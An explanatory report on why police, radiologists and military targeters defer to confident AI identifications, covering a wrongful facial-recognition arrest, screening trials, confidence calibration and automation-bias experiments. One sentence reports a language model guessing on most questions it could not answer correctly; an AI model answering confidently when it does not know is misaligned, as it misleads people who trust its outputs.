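# Deference to confident AI identifications by police, radiologists and military targeters

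## How a person comes to act on an AI identification

An AI identification is the output of a computer system that puts a name to a face, marks a spot on a scan as a suspected tumour or classifies a building as a military target. Police forces, hospitals and armed forces seldom act on these outputs automatically. Instead, a person, called the operator, decides whether to act on them. The operator is supposed to accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, but sometimes accepts a wrong one.

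On July 14, 2025, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, on a warrant for bank fraud in and around Fargo, North Dakota, more than 1,000 miles away. Police in the neighbouring city of West Fargo had run a face search using Clearview AI, whose maker has scraped billions of photographs from the internet, and it had returned Lipps as a possible match. Fargo detectives acted on the match, and a judge signed the warrant. Lipps, who says she had never been to North Dakota, spent more than five months in jail. Her defence eventually produced bank records that she says place her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. The detective, the prosecutor and the judge then agreed to dismiss the charges. The Fargo police chief has acknowledged errors (Sottile, CNN, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*). Lipps sued the city and the detective in September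 2026 (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*), and the suit is pending.

### From a face search to a warrant

A face search begins with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that is often a still from a security camera. Garvie (2023), writing for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, describes the steps that follow. The software converts the face into a template, a mathematical representation, and compares it with the templates in a gallery, a database of known faces such as booking or driver's licence photos. It then returns a candidate list of the gallery faces it scored as most similar, usually with the closest at the top. This similarity score is the algorithm's measure of how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person.

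The system reports a match only when its score is above a set threshold. NIST (2019), the US standards institute that tests these algorithms, distinguishes two uses. In what it calls identification, the threshold is above zero, so weak candidates are dropped and the list can come back empty. In investigation, the threshold is zero, so the search returns the most similar faces it has, however poor the resemblance, and someone must choose among them. Face recognition researchers stressed in written evidence to the UK Parliament that in legal and forensic work the software does not "recognise" anyone, and that the human who picks a face from the list makes the final decision about identity.

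Detroit has unusually detailed rules for face recognition searches. Its police adopted them in 2024 to settle a suit by Robert Williams, who was arrested in January 2020 after a false match. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest of this kind, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which helped to represent him. The rules are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). A detective may request a search only for certain violent crimes and home invasions. An examiner in a specialist unit assesses the probe image, rejects it if the quality is too poor, searches a gallery that includes mugshots and may select one candidate as an "investigative lead". A second examiner and a supervisor must approve the lead. The detective then receives a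 report warning, in capitals, that the lead is not a positive identification.

The detective must then find independent evidence, such as DNA or phone data, whose errors do not depend on the search or on whatever made the search go wrong. A witness who picks the suspect out of a lineup is not enough. Two commanding officers must approve in writing before the detective can make an arrest or ask the prosecutor for a warrant. Six members of the department, including the detective, handle the match. Fargo's detectives, by contrast, worked from another department's search, on a system that their chief says Fargo's police leadership did not know about.

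### From a mammogram to a recall

Breast screening used a second reader to check the first long before AI. In most European countries, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a consensus meeting or an arbiter then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, according to *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*. Missing a cancer delays its diagnosis, and recalling a woman needlessly burdens her and uses up the clinic's time.

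In this routine, AI marks the image, scores the whole examination, or does both. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reproduces the mammograms of a 71-year-old woman with an invasive cancer. The software had outlined the cancer and given it a level of suspicion, and the clinic recalled her. In MASAI, a randomised trial in a Swedish screening programme, the software scored examinations from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, two read those scored 10, and the radiologists could use the software's output as support. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI, against 5.0 with standard reading, and that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

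The score in MASAI could influence a radiologist's opinion of an image. It also determined how many radiologists would read the image, which matters when the software scores a cancer too low. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study, found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. Under MASAI's rule, roughly one in eight of those cancers would have been read by only one radiologist. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of them.

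A hospital can also have radiologists read examinations without seeing the AI result. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, summarised in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read every examination this way. If the software's risk score passed a set threshold, the examination went to the consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it.

### From a proposed target to a strike

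Armed forces publish much less about their procedures, which also vary between forces, so only a general outline is possible. A decision-support system is software that recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person. In targeting, such a system may combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted communications, and propose a person, vehicle or building as a target. An analyst checks the proposal against its source material and other intelligence, then either drops it or builds a file recording what the object is, why it counts as a military objective and who else is nearby. A commander, often with a lawyer's advice, weighs the expected military gain against the expected harm to civilians and approves or refuses the strike. If the strike is approved, an aircrew or artillery unit carries it out.

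A judge who signs an arrest warrant and a commander who approves a strike both usually rely on a file that someone else has put together. By the time they see it, a resemblance may have become a named suspect, or a pattern in sensor data a described target. A patient recalled after a scan has more tests, so a false alarm can still be caught before treatment, whereas a strike cannot be undone.

### Why a person stands between output and action

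Institutions want a human check partly because the systems make mistakes that can't be detected from their scores. NIST found in 2019 that for at least 5% of images, the search often put the right person first on the list, but with a similarity score so low that it couldn't be used to tell true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide. Those figures describe the algorithms of 2019, but Detroit's rules still warn about poor pictures that make the score uninformative.

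A person can also use information that never went into the system. A face search does not establish where someone was at the time of a crime, and checking that takes no skill at comparing faces. Lipps's lawyers say that officers knew she lived in Tennessee. The lawyers also say they have seen no investigation of whether she was in North Dakota at the time of the thefts.

The law can hold people responsible for checking an AI identification before they act on it. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a wrongful-arrest suit in which the plaintiff accuses a detective of relying solely on a face match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also denied the detective immunity at this stage of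 the case. In war, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of civilian AI systems classed as high-risk, and it mentions automation bias, the habit of relying too heavily on a machine's output. This duty does not apply yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites a European Parliament warning that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, and that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective.

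Responsibility fits awkwardly with the other two purposes because a person can still be held responsible when those purposes are not met. If a detective acts on a false match, the victim can still sue the detective, whether or not the detective had any realistic way to spot the mistake.

### Four premises

The case for the human check rests on four premises about the operator:

1. The operator knows what the output means and what it rests on.
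2. The operator can tell right outputs from wrong ones.
3. The operator forms a judgement independently of the output.
4. The operator has the time, the authority and a reason to refuse.

The check fails if any one of these premises fails, so strength on one does not make up for weakness on another. An expert in comparing faces is a weak safeguard with only five seconds per face, and so is a patient detective who has misunderstood what the computer compared. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong and *q* the chance that the operator accepts a wrong output. The chance that somebody acts on a wrong output is then *p* × *q*. Better software lowers *p*, while the human check affects only *q*. An operator who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones may still refuse some wrong ones, but only by refusing right ones at the same rate.

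People can misunderstand what an AI identification is based on, as detectives in Fargo did. West Fargo's police had searched with the photo on a fake ID that a suspect had used. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that the search had also included surveillance pictures of the suspect. Even a perfect match would only have established whose face was on the card, and a fraudster can put anyone's face on a card. People can also misread the results when the culprit has no photo in the gallery. Detroit's report form includes a warning that any result is then false, though the list looks much the same as it would if the culprit were in the gallery.

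It is hard to tell a correct match from a wrong one because facial recognition software selects for resemblance. When it errs, it tends to return an innocent person who looks like the culprit. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, a review of known cases, ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler report that in some cases the only confirmation police obtained was an officer's own comparison of the two photos, which repeated the software's task on faces it had already found alike.

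Much of the value of a second judgement comes from its independence, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the software puts forward the wrong person in 1 search out of 100, and an examiner who knew nothing of the match would wrongly accept 1 in 10 of those pairs. If the match doesn't influence the examiner, both are wrong in 1 search in 1,000. If the examiner simply goes along with the match, both are wrong in 1 search in 100, the same error rate as the software alone. Detroit's second examiner and supervisor likewise add protection only to the extent that each of them looks afresh. Hiding the output, as ScreenTrustCAD did, removes its influence, but a lookalike or a blurred picture can still mislead both the person and the software.

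The Fargo police chief told CNN that investigators had taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI". Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) describes the one step that is public, in which a detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driver's licence photo. PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that the detective wrote in court documents that she appeared to match on facial features, body type and hairstyle. These photographs were new, but the detective chose them because of the AI match, and they could confirm little beyond the resemblance that had produced it. It is unclear what other evidence, if any, tied Lipps to the crimes.

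Even a skilled and independent reader can have little opportunity to refuse an AI identification. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists in screening programmes read hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer. A detective who rejects a match may be giving up the only lead in the case. Still, people do refuse. West Fargo's detectives had the same match to Lipps for a fraud in their own city, but they judged that they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone and sent nothing to the prosecutor. Their evidence may have differed from Fargo's, but the match itself did not compel anyone to act on it.

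### Automation bias

One way the check breaks down is automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves, even against contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study of cars, aircraft and missile defence, distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when police arrest someone a search wrongly put forward. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour in a mammogram with a low score. The study also includes a naval case in which people did harm by trusting the automation too little, a tendency known as algorithm aversion.

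Automation bias most directly affects whether the operator judges independently. The other premises can be false even without automation bias. For example, Fargo's detectives were wrong about which pictures had gone into the search, and they could have made the same mistake about a tip from a human colleague.

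## What a confidence score says about the chance of error

Operators can easily misread the number that often comes with an AI identification. Police in Florida arrested a man named Robert Dillon after face recognition software reported a "93%" match. A similarity score like this measures only resemblance, so it doesn't mean there were 93 chances in 100 that he was the culprit. A detective needs the probability that this particular match is correct, which neither the score nor the algorithm's average accuracy in tests provides.

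### From two photographs to a score

*Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, divides a face recognition algorithm into three parts. A detector finds the face, then usually rotates, crops and shrinks it. The resulting image may be only 112 by 112 pixels, too coarse to show skin pores or single hairs. A feature extractor, today a neural network, turns those pixels into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network to produce similar templates from two photographs of the same person, even when the lighting, pose or age differs. A comparator then calculates a single similarity score from two templates.

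The comparison itself is usually simple. One common method treats the templates **a** and **b** as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

*s* = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if they are nearly at right angles. The formula doesn't include how many other people would score as high or where anyone was at the time of the crime.

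Developers can also put the score on any scale they like. In *Face Recognition*, a talk about NIST's tests, Grother (2026) gave several algorithms' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm scored the pair at 6803.72 and a 2025 algorithm at 0.4118, and both counted as strong matches. A 2014 algorithm scored it at 0.562, but that match failed.

The two newer scores were strong because comparisons between different people rarely score that high. The false match rate is the share of such comparisons that score at or above a given level. For both newer algorithms, it was below 5 in 10 million at the score they gave Lennon, while for the 2014 score of 0.562 it was 2 in 1,000. The owner of a system chooses its threshold with this rate in mind. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

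Even with the same algorithm and threshold, the risk of a false match varies between groups of people. In Grother's results for men aged 20 to 35, comparisons of two different men produced a false match about once in 24,000 when both were from eastern Europe and about once in 1,550 when both were from West Africa.

### Why 93% alike is not 93% likely

A system with a low false match rate can still produce matches that are likely to be wrong. The false match rate is how often comparisons of two different people score at or above the threshold *T*, or P(score ≥ *T* | different people). A detective with a high-scoring match needs to know how often such matches involve different people, or P(different people | score ≥ *T*). Calculating that also requires the base rate, which is how often pairs of this kind show the same person.

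A confidence figure is calibrated if it agrees with how often the system is right. Of all the outputs to which a calibrated system assigns 90%, 90% are correct:

P(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*

Similarity scores are not the probabilities that each candidate is the person in the probe image. Suppose a candidate list shows three different people at 93%, 91% and 90%. These scores add up to 274%, but the probabilities could not add up to more than 100%, because at most one of the three can be the person in the image.

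A system's average accuracy can hide large differences between cases. If a system correctly identifies all 980 good photographs in a test but only 10 of the 20 poor ones, it is 99% accurate overall. Its accuracy on poor photographs is 50%, which is the relevant figure for a detective who has a poor photograph.

To turn similarity scores into calibrated probabilities, someone would have to measure how often same-person and different-person pairs reach each score, using images as poor as the probe image, and then combine the result with the base rate. In a police search, the base rate is hard to know because nobody yet knows whether the gallery includes the culprit. In experiments on displaying scores, researchers have tested whether operators would use a calibrated figure well.

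### One comparison or twelve million

NIST distinguishes one-to-one verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, as in unlocking a phone, from one-to-many search, which looks for a person in a database. When police search booking photos for an unknown thief, they compare one face with many, so there are far more chances that someone will match only because they look like the thief.

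Apple puts the false match rate of its Face ID phone lock, roughly the chance that a stranger's face opens the phone, at about 1 in 1,000,000. If police compare one probe image with 12 million people, none of them the culprit, at the same rate per comparison, the expected number of false matches is 12,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 12. NIST often compares algorithms at a setting where 3 in 1,000 searches for an absent person return a false match. In a search of 12 million people, that requires a false match rate of about 1 in 4 billion per comparison (0.003/12,000,000), if each comparison is independent.

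The software picks faces that resemble the one being searched, so its false matches are lookalikes rather than a random sample of the gallery. According to Grother, some of the high scores between supposedly different people in NIST's gallery of 12 million come from twins and siblings. Others come from clerical errors that put one person in the database under two identities.

A larger gallery is more likely to include the culprit, but it also includes more lookalikes. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which opposes police reliance on a face match in an Ohio criminal case, puts Clearview AI's gallery at more than 70 billion images.

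A score threshold is supposed to protect those lookalikes when the culprit is not in the database. According to NPL (2025), the UK's national measurement laboratory, an accurate system should return no candidates above the threshold in that case. Police give up this protection when they run searches with the threshold set at zero.

### NIST's results and the quality of the image

On good photographs, the best algorithms make very few errors. The National Academies report that leading algorithms from 2023 found the right entry in 99.9% of searches of 12 million mugshots. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a talk by a face recognition vendor, Klare (2025) reported that accuracy in one-to-one mugshot comparisons had hardly changed in three years, while errors on faces turned more than 45 degrees from the camera had fallen by more than two-thirds. IDEMIA Public Security (2026),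 the vendor that came first in NIST's latest searches of 12 million mugshots, says that it cut its search errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% in about a year.

The 99.9% figure covers only searches for people who are in the gallery. NIST separately measures how often a search for someone who is absent returns a false match above the threshold. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, published by the vendor Neurotechnology, gives older results for both rates, for the best algorithm in a gallery of 12 million mugshots. At a threshold that produced false matches in 0.3% of searches for people who were absent, the algorithm missed 0.12% of the people who were present. The chance that a hit is right depends on both rates and on the share of searches that are for people who are absent.

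Grother said a face search will succeed "100% of the time" if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the gallery holds a photograph of the person that is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the probe image has only limited quality problems. Even then, Grother listed caveats, including twins and partly covered faces. A detective can check some of these conditions, such as the age of the software, but usually cannot tell whether the gallery holds a photograph of the culprit.

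Some image quality problems matter more than others. Grother added a 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people's photos, then used ten algorithms to search for it with other photographs of the same person. Some photographs with deep shadow, or with the face in full profile, still brought the portrait up first with a high score. One photograph failed to bring it into the top 50. Another brought it up first but with only a weak score, so a correct match can have a weak score.

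Algorithms find it harder to recognise faces in video than in still portraits. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage. On an airport-style concourse, with 48,000 people in the gallery, the miss rate fell from 35% to 5%. On television news footage it fell from 62% to 20%, even though that gallery held only 935 people. Celebrities in news footage often look well away from the camera, and their gallery photographs are not taken under controlled conditions. In a separate test with long lenses and cooperative subjects, recognition was possible at 300 metres but got much worse from 650 metres.

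Poor images cause false matches as well as misses. In the results Grother presented, both error rates rose as faces turned away from the camera. An image of 32 by 24 pixels can also score high against a photograph of somebody else, because the algorithm was not built for images that small. A threshold that works well for mugshots may therefore wrongly match far more innocent people when the probe image is a grainy still from a shop camera.

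The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that accuracy is much lower on surveillance images than on controlled photographs, and harder to measure. This helps explain why the National Academies reported 99.9% success when Detroit's police chief had estimated in 2020 that the technology, used by itself, would misidentify people 96% of the time. The chief's figure, quoted in the ACLU's brief, was a rough estimate, and the software has improved since. But it concerned real police searches, where images are often poor and the culprit may not be in the gallery.

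### How often a hit is right

Suppose, for illustration, that the culprit is in the gallery with probability 0.5 and that the system returns either one face or none. With a good image, it returns the culprit with probability 0.9 if he is in the gallery. If it does not return him, either because he is absent or because the search missed him, it returns an innocent lookalike with probability 0.3. With a grainy image, these probabilities are 0.5 for the culprit and 0.8 for the lookalike.

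| Step | Good image | Grainy image |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit is in the gallery | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| System returns him if he is there | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Right hit | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| No right hit | 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| System then returns a lookalike | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Wrong hit | 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165 | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 |
| Any hit | 0.45 + 0.165 = 0.615 | 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.85 |
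| Share of hits that are right | 0.45 / 0.615 ≈ 73% | 0.25 / 0.85 ≈ 29% |

So a hit from a good image is right about 73% of the time, and a hit from a grainy image about 29%. In 1,000 searches of each type, the grainy images would produce 850 hits and the good ones 615. A police force that judged its software by the number of leads would wrongly think it worked better on grainy images.

The base rate matters just as much. If the probability that the culprit is in the gallery is 0.9 and the image is good, the probability of a right hit is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and that of a wrong hit is 0.19 × 0.3 = 0.057. A hit is then right 0.81/0.867, or about 93%, of the time. If the probability that he is in the gallery is only 0.1, the figures are 0.09 and 0.91 × 0.3 = 0.273, and a hit is right about 25% of the time. The software and image quality are the same in both cases, and a hit could show the same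 similarity score.

With the threshold set to zero, the system always returns a face, so the 0.3 for the good image becomes 1. At the original base rate of 0.5, the top candidate is then right 45% of the time. That can still be a useful lead in a search of millions of people, but it is a poor basis for an arrest.

### A flag on a mammogram

In breast screening the base rate is very low. The Swedish MASAI trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI. Suppose that 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, and that the software flags 90% of the women with cancer and 10% of those without. The last two figures are invented for illustration. Among 10,000 women:

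- 60 have cancer, and the software flags 0.9 × 60 = 54 of them.
- 9,940 do not, and the software flags 0.1 × 9,940 = 994 of them.
- The software flags 1,048 women in all, so a flag is right 54/1,048, or about 5%, of the time.

This software would be 90% accurate, since it classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 women correctly, but about 19 in 20 of its flags would be false alarms. Software that never flagged anyone would be 99.4% accurate but would find no cancers.

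The flag is still useful, because about 5% of flagged women have cancer, compared with 0.6% of all the women. That is a good reason to look again, though not to diagnose cancer. A radiologist who dismissed every flag would be right about 95% of the time but would dismiss 54 of the 60 cancers. A missing flag is reassuring, because only 6 of the 8,952 unflagged women have cancer, or about 1 in 1,500.

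The same software's flags would be right much more often in a clinic for women with symptoms. If 1 in 5 of them had cancer, the software would correctly flag 1,800 out of 10,000 and wrongly flag 800, so 69% of its flags would be right. A displayed figure of 69% would therefore be calibrated in the clinic but far too high in the screening programme.

### A target classifier on unfamiliar images

Confidence scores can also become unreliable when the images change. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first used data from a sensor looking at an angle for a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly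 overhead. It was right only about 25% of the time, but Simpson said "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

On 100 outputs, each given 90% confidence, the program would have made about 75 errors, compared with about 10 for a calibrated system. Simpson blamed unsuitable training data. The published account doesn't say how many images were tested, so it shows that a large gap between confidence and accuracy can occur, but not how common such gaps are.

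The way many image classifiers compute confidence makes this kind of error possible. The classifier produces a raw number *z* for each category it knows, then converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the raw numbers for a picture are 4 for a missile, 1.5 for a truck and 0.5 for a building. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6, which add up to 60.7. The missile's share is 54.6/60.7, or 90%, but this is only relative to the other categories on the list. Even if the picture showed a water tank, these three shares would still add up to 1 unless the developers had added a category for unknown objects.

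Systems that can decline to answer may still guess. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, OpenAI's language model GPT-6.2 Astra, run at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly (Artificial Analysis, "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", November 2026).

Military systems have been used on scenes unlike those in their training data. ARI, a US advocacy group that wants a legal minimum of human control over lethal force, described one case in an April 2026 paper. The image recognition part of Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery, initially had training data only from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine and the US tried to use Maven to monitor refugee movements, it was of little use until its developers added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. ARI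 does not report the system's confidence scores from before that change.

Face recognition has a similar weakness. According to the National Academies, developers rarely train these systems on images from the places where police or border guards will use them. An officer looking at a candidate list would need to know how the algorithm performs on images from the camera being used, and a similarity score does not show this.

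## Telling deference from justified reliance

An operator who accepts a wrong AI identification has not necessarily relied on the system too much. If the system is right far more often than the operator would be alone, following it may be the best available policy, even though it will sometimes lead to a wrong arrest or a needless recall.

Deference means accepting an output because the system produced it, regardless of what the operator's own review of the case shows or would have shown. Reliance is justified when the operator has good reason to think the system does better than they do on cases of this kind, and would still reject an output given strong evidence against it. The two look alike until such evidence turns up. For example, a detective who seeks a warrant for the person the software identified could be doing either, but is deferring if they already have phone records that place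 the suspect in another state at the time of the crime.

### The flight experiments

Research on automation bias began in aviation in the 1990s, as computers took over tasks such as plotting routes and diagnosing faults. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. They traced such errors to pilots who relied on the automation's cues, such as a computer message, instead of carefully checking the instruments themselves.

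To find out whether automation causes the errors, researchers have to compare people who have it with people who don't. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes such an experiment with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to press the right button for each of 100 events. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

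Those students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students working without it. On average, they also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. On the 88 events where the aid was right, the aided students scored 83.03 and the unaided students 71.85. That leaves 5.64 and 11.83 for the other 12 events, so the aided students gained about 11 correct responses when the aid was right and lost about 6 when it failed. This split is rough because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, as noticing it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) appears to report the same experiment, and according to its abstract,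 the unaided participants outperformed the others. In the NASA figures, they did so only on the events where the aid failed.

A student who followed the aid every time would have scored 88, almost exactly the average for the aided students. They could have scored 100 by relying on the gauges, which were always right.

Skitka then compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs to test whether a second person would help. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as individuals did, and an on-screen reminder to verify made no difference either. Students whose training covered automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 out of six, against 3.84 with normal training), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

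These results don't show whether the students saw the gauges and disregarded them or never looked. Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing, and told them how reliable each source was. They generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer, which suggests that the errors in the simulator came from not checking the gauges. This evidence is indirect because the students reading the scenario, unlike those in the simulator, didn't have to operate a joystick at the same time.

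In two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear plant, one source recommended an action and the other recommended doing nothing. Students tended to side with whichever source recommended acting, except in the car scenario when stopping the car was dangerous. AI identifications usually propose an action too, so some apparent deference to AI may be a preference for acting.

### Trust, complacency and anchoring

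Trust is an attitude, and people can defer to a system they don't trust very much. Students in the first experiment estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor measure of deference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent research, treats trust and deference as needing separate measures.

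In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias, which psychologists had mostly studied separately, and proposed a single model of both based on attention. They found that complacency, a failure to look, arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This fits Skitka's students, who had to keep a joystick moving, better than it fits the Fargo case, where the detective did look at more photographs of Angela Lipps before concluding that she matched.

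Anchoring is the pull of a first number on a later estimate, whether the number comes from a computer, a colleague or a roll of the dice. Researchers often measure the pull of advice with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI estimates 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it.

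Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts make such estimates for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. In their statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. They call this a moderate anchoring effect, but note that it is generally rational to give independent, well-meant advice a weight of about 0.5, and that people typically give it only about 0.3. Equal weighting is sensible when a second opinion is of similar quality, so the average weight alone can't show that the experts were biased.

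### Counting the errors

The simplest measures use only the operator's final decision. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) defines over-reliance as accepting a wrong recommendation and under-reliance as rejecting a right one. The over-reliance rate is then *q*, the chance that the operator accepts a recommendation when it is wrong, and the under-reliance rate is *r*, the chance that the operator rejects one when it is right.

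However, an examiner who would have picked the same wrong face without any software also counts as over-reliant on this measure. To exclude such cases, researchers record the person's judgement before showing the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when the two disagree and one of them is right:

| First judgement | AI output | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
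| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

Suppose an operator disagrees with the AI in 50 yes-or-no cases, of which the AI is right in 40. The operator switches to the AI's answer in 30 of those 40 cases and in 6 of the other 10. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for several measures of this. The switch fraction is 36/50, or 72%, which could be good or bad. Relative AI reliance, the share of the AI's useful corrections that the operator accepted, is 30/40, or 75%. Relative self-reliance, the share of the operator's own right answers that they kept despite wrong advice, is 4/10, or 40%. The operator therefore switched in 60% of the cases where the AI was wrong, almost as often as the 75% where it was right.

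In the pathology experiment, participants abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. Rosbach and colleagues compare this with rates of 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. No group repeated the task without AI advice, so some of these reversals may have occurred simply because people are inconsistent when they estimate the same thing twice. The method can't detect reliance when the first judgement and the AI agree, because nobody can tell whether the person would have kept that judgement if the AI had disagreed.

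### When overruling adds errors

Suppose that an AI system is right in 923 of 1,000 cases, and that each case has only two possible answers, so overruling a wrong output always gives the right one. An operator who defers every time makes 77 errors. Another operator overrules 30% of the wrong outputs and only 5% of the right ones:

| | Defers every time | Overrules some outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 77 | 0.70 × 77 = 53.9 |
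| Right outputs refused | 0 | 0.05 × 923 = 46.2 |
| Total errors | 77 | about 100 |

The second operator is six times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one, but makes about 23 more errors because there are so many more right outputs to overrule.

The break-even point follows from the same arithmetic. If *p* is the chance that an output is wrong, the operator's error rate is *pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*, and the error rate of pure deference is *p*. The operator improves on deference if

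*pq* + (1 − *p*)*r* < *p*

which rearranges to

(1 − *q*) / *r* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

The left side is how many times more likely the operator is to overrule a wrong output than a right one. Here it is 0.30/0.05 = 6, while the right side is 0.923/0.077, or about 12. The inequality holds only if more than half of the outputs the operator overrules are wrong, and here only about 23 of 69 are.

The answer changes if one kind of error is worse. If accepting a wrong output does *k* times as much harm as refusing a right one, the left side is multiplied by *k*, and the second operator breaks even at *k* = 2. If a wrongful arrest is ten times as bad as a missed lead, pure deference does 77 × 10 = 770 units of harm and the second operator does 539 + 46 = 585, so the second operator is a better safeguard despite making more mistakes.

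It also changes with the quality of the outputs. In the earlier example of face searches with grainy images, only 29% of hits were correct. The right side is then 0.29/0.71, or about 0.4, so even an operator who refused hits at random would make fewer errors than one who accepted them all.

### The same accuracy with different errors

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they demand before saying yes. If *H* is the share of true cases to which they say yes and *F* the share of false ones, then

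*d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

where Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination. The criterion, *c*, is lower when people need less evidence to say yes.

A hypothetical examiner judges 100 pairs of photographs of the same person and 100 pairs of different people. Working alone, the examiner accepts 80 of the same-person pairs and 10 of the different-person pairs as matches, so *d′* is 2.12 and *c* is 0.22. With the software's matches on the screen, the examiner accepts 90 and 20. *d′* is still 2.12 and the examiner is right 170 times out of 200 in both cases, but *c* has dropped to −0.22 and the examiner makes twice as many false identifications.

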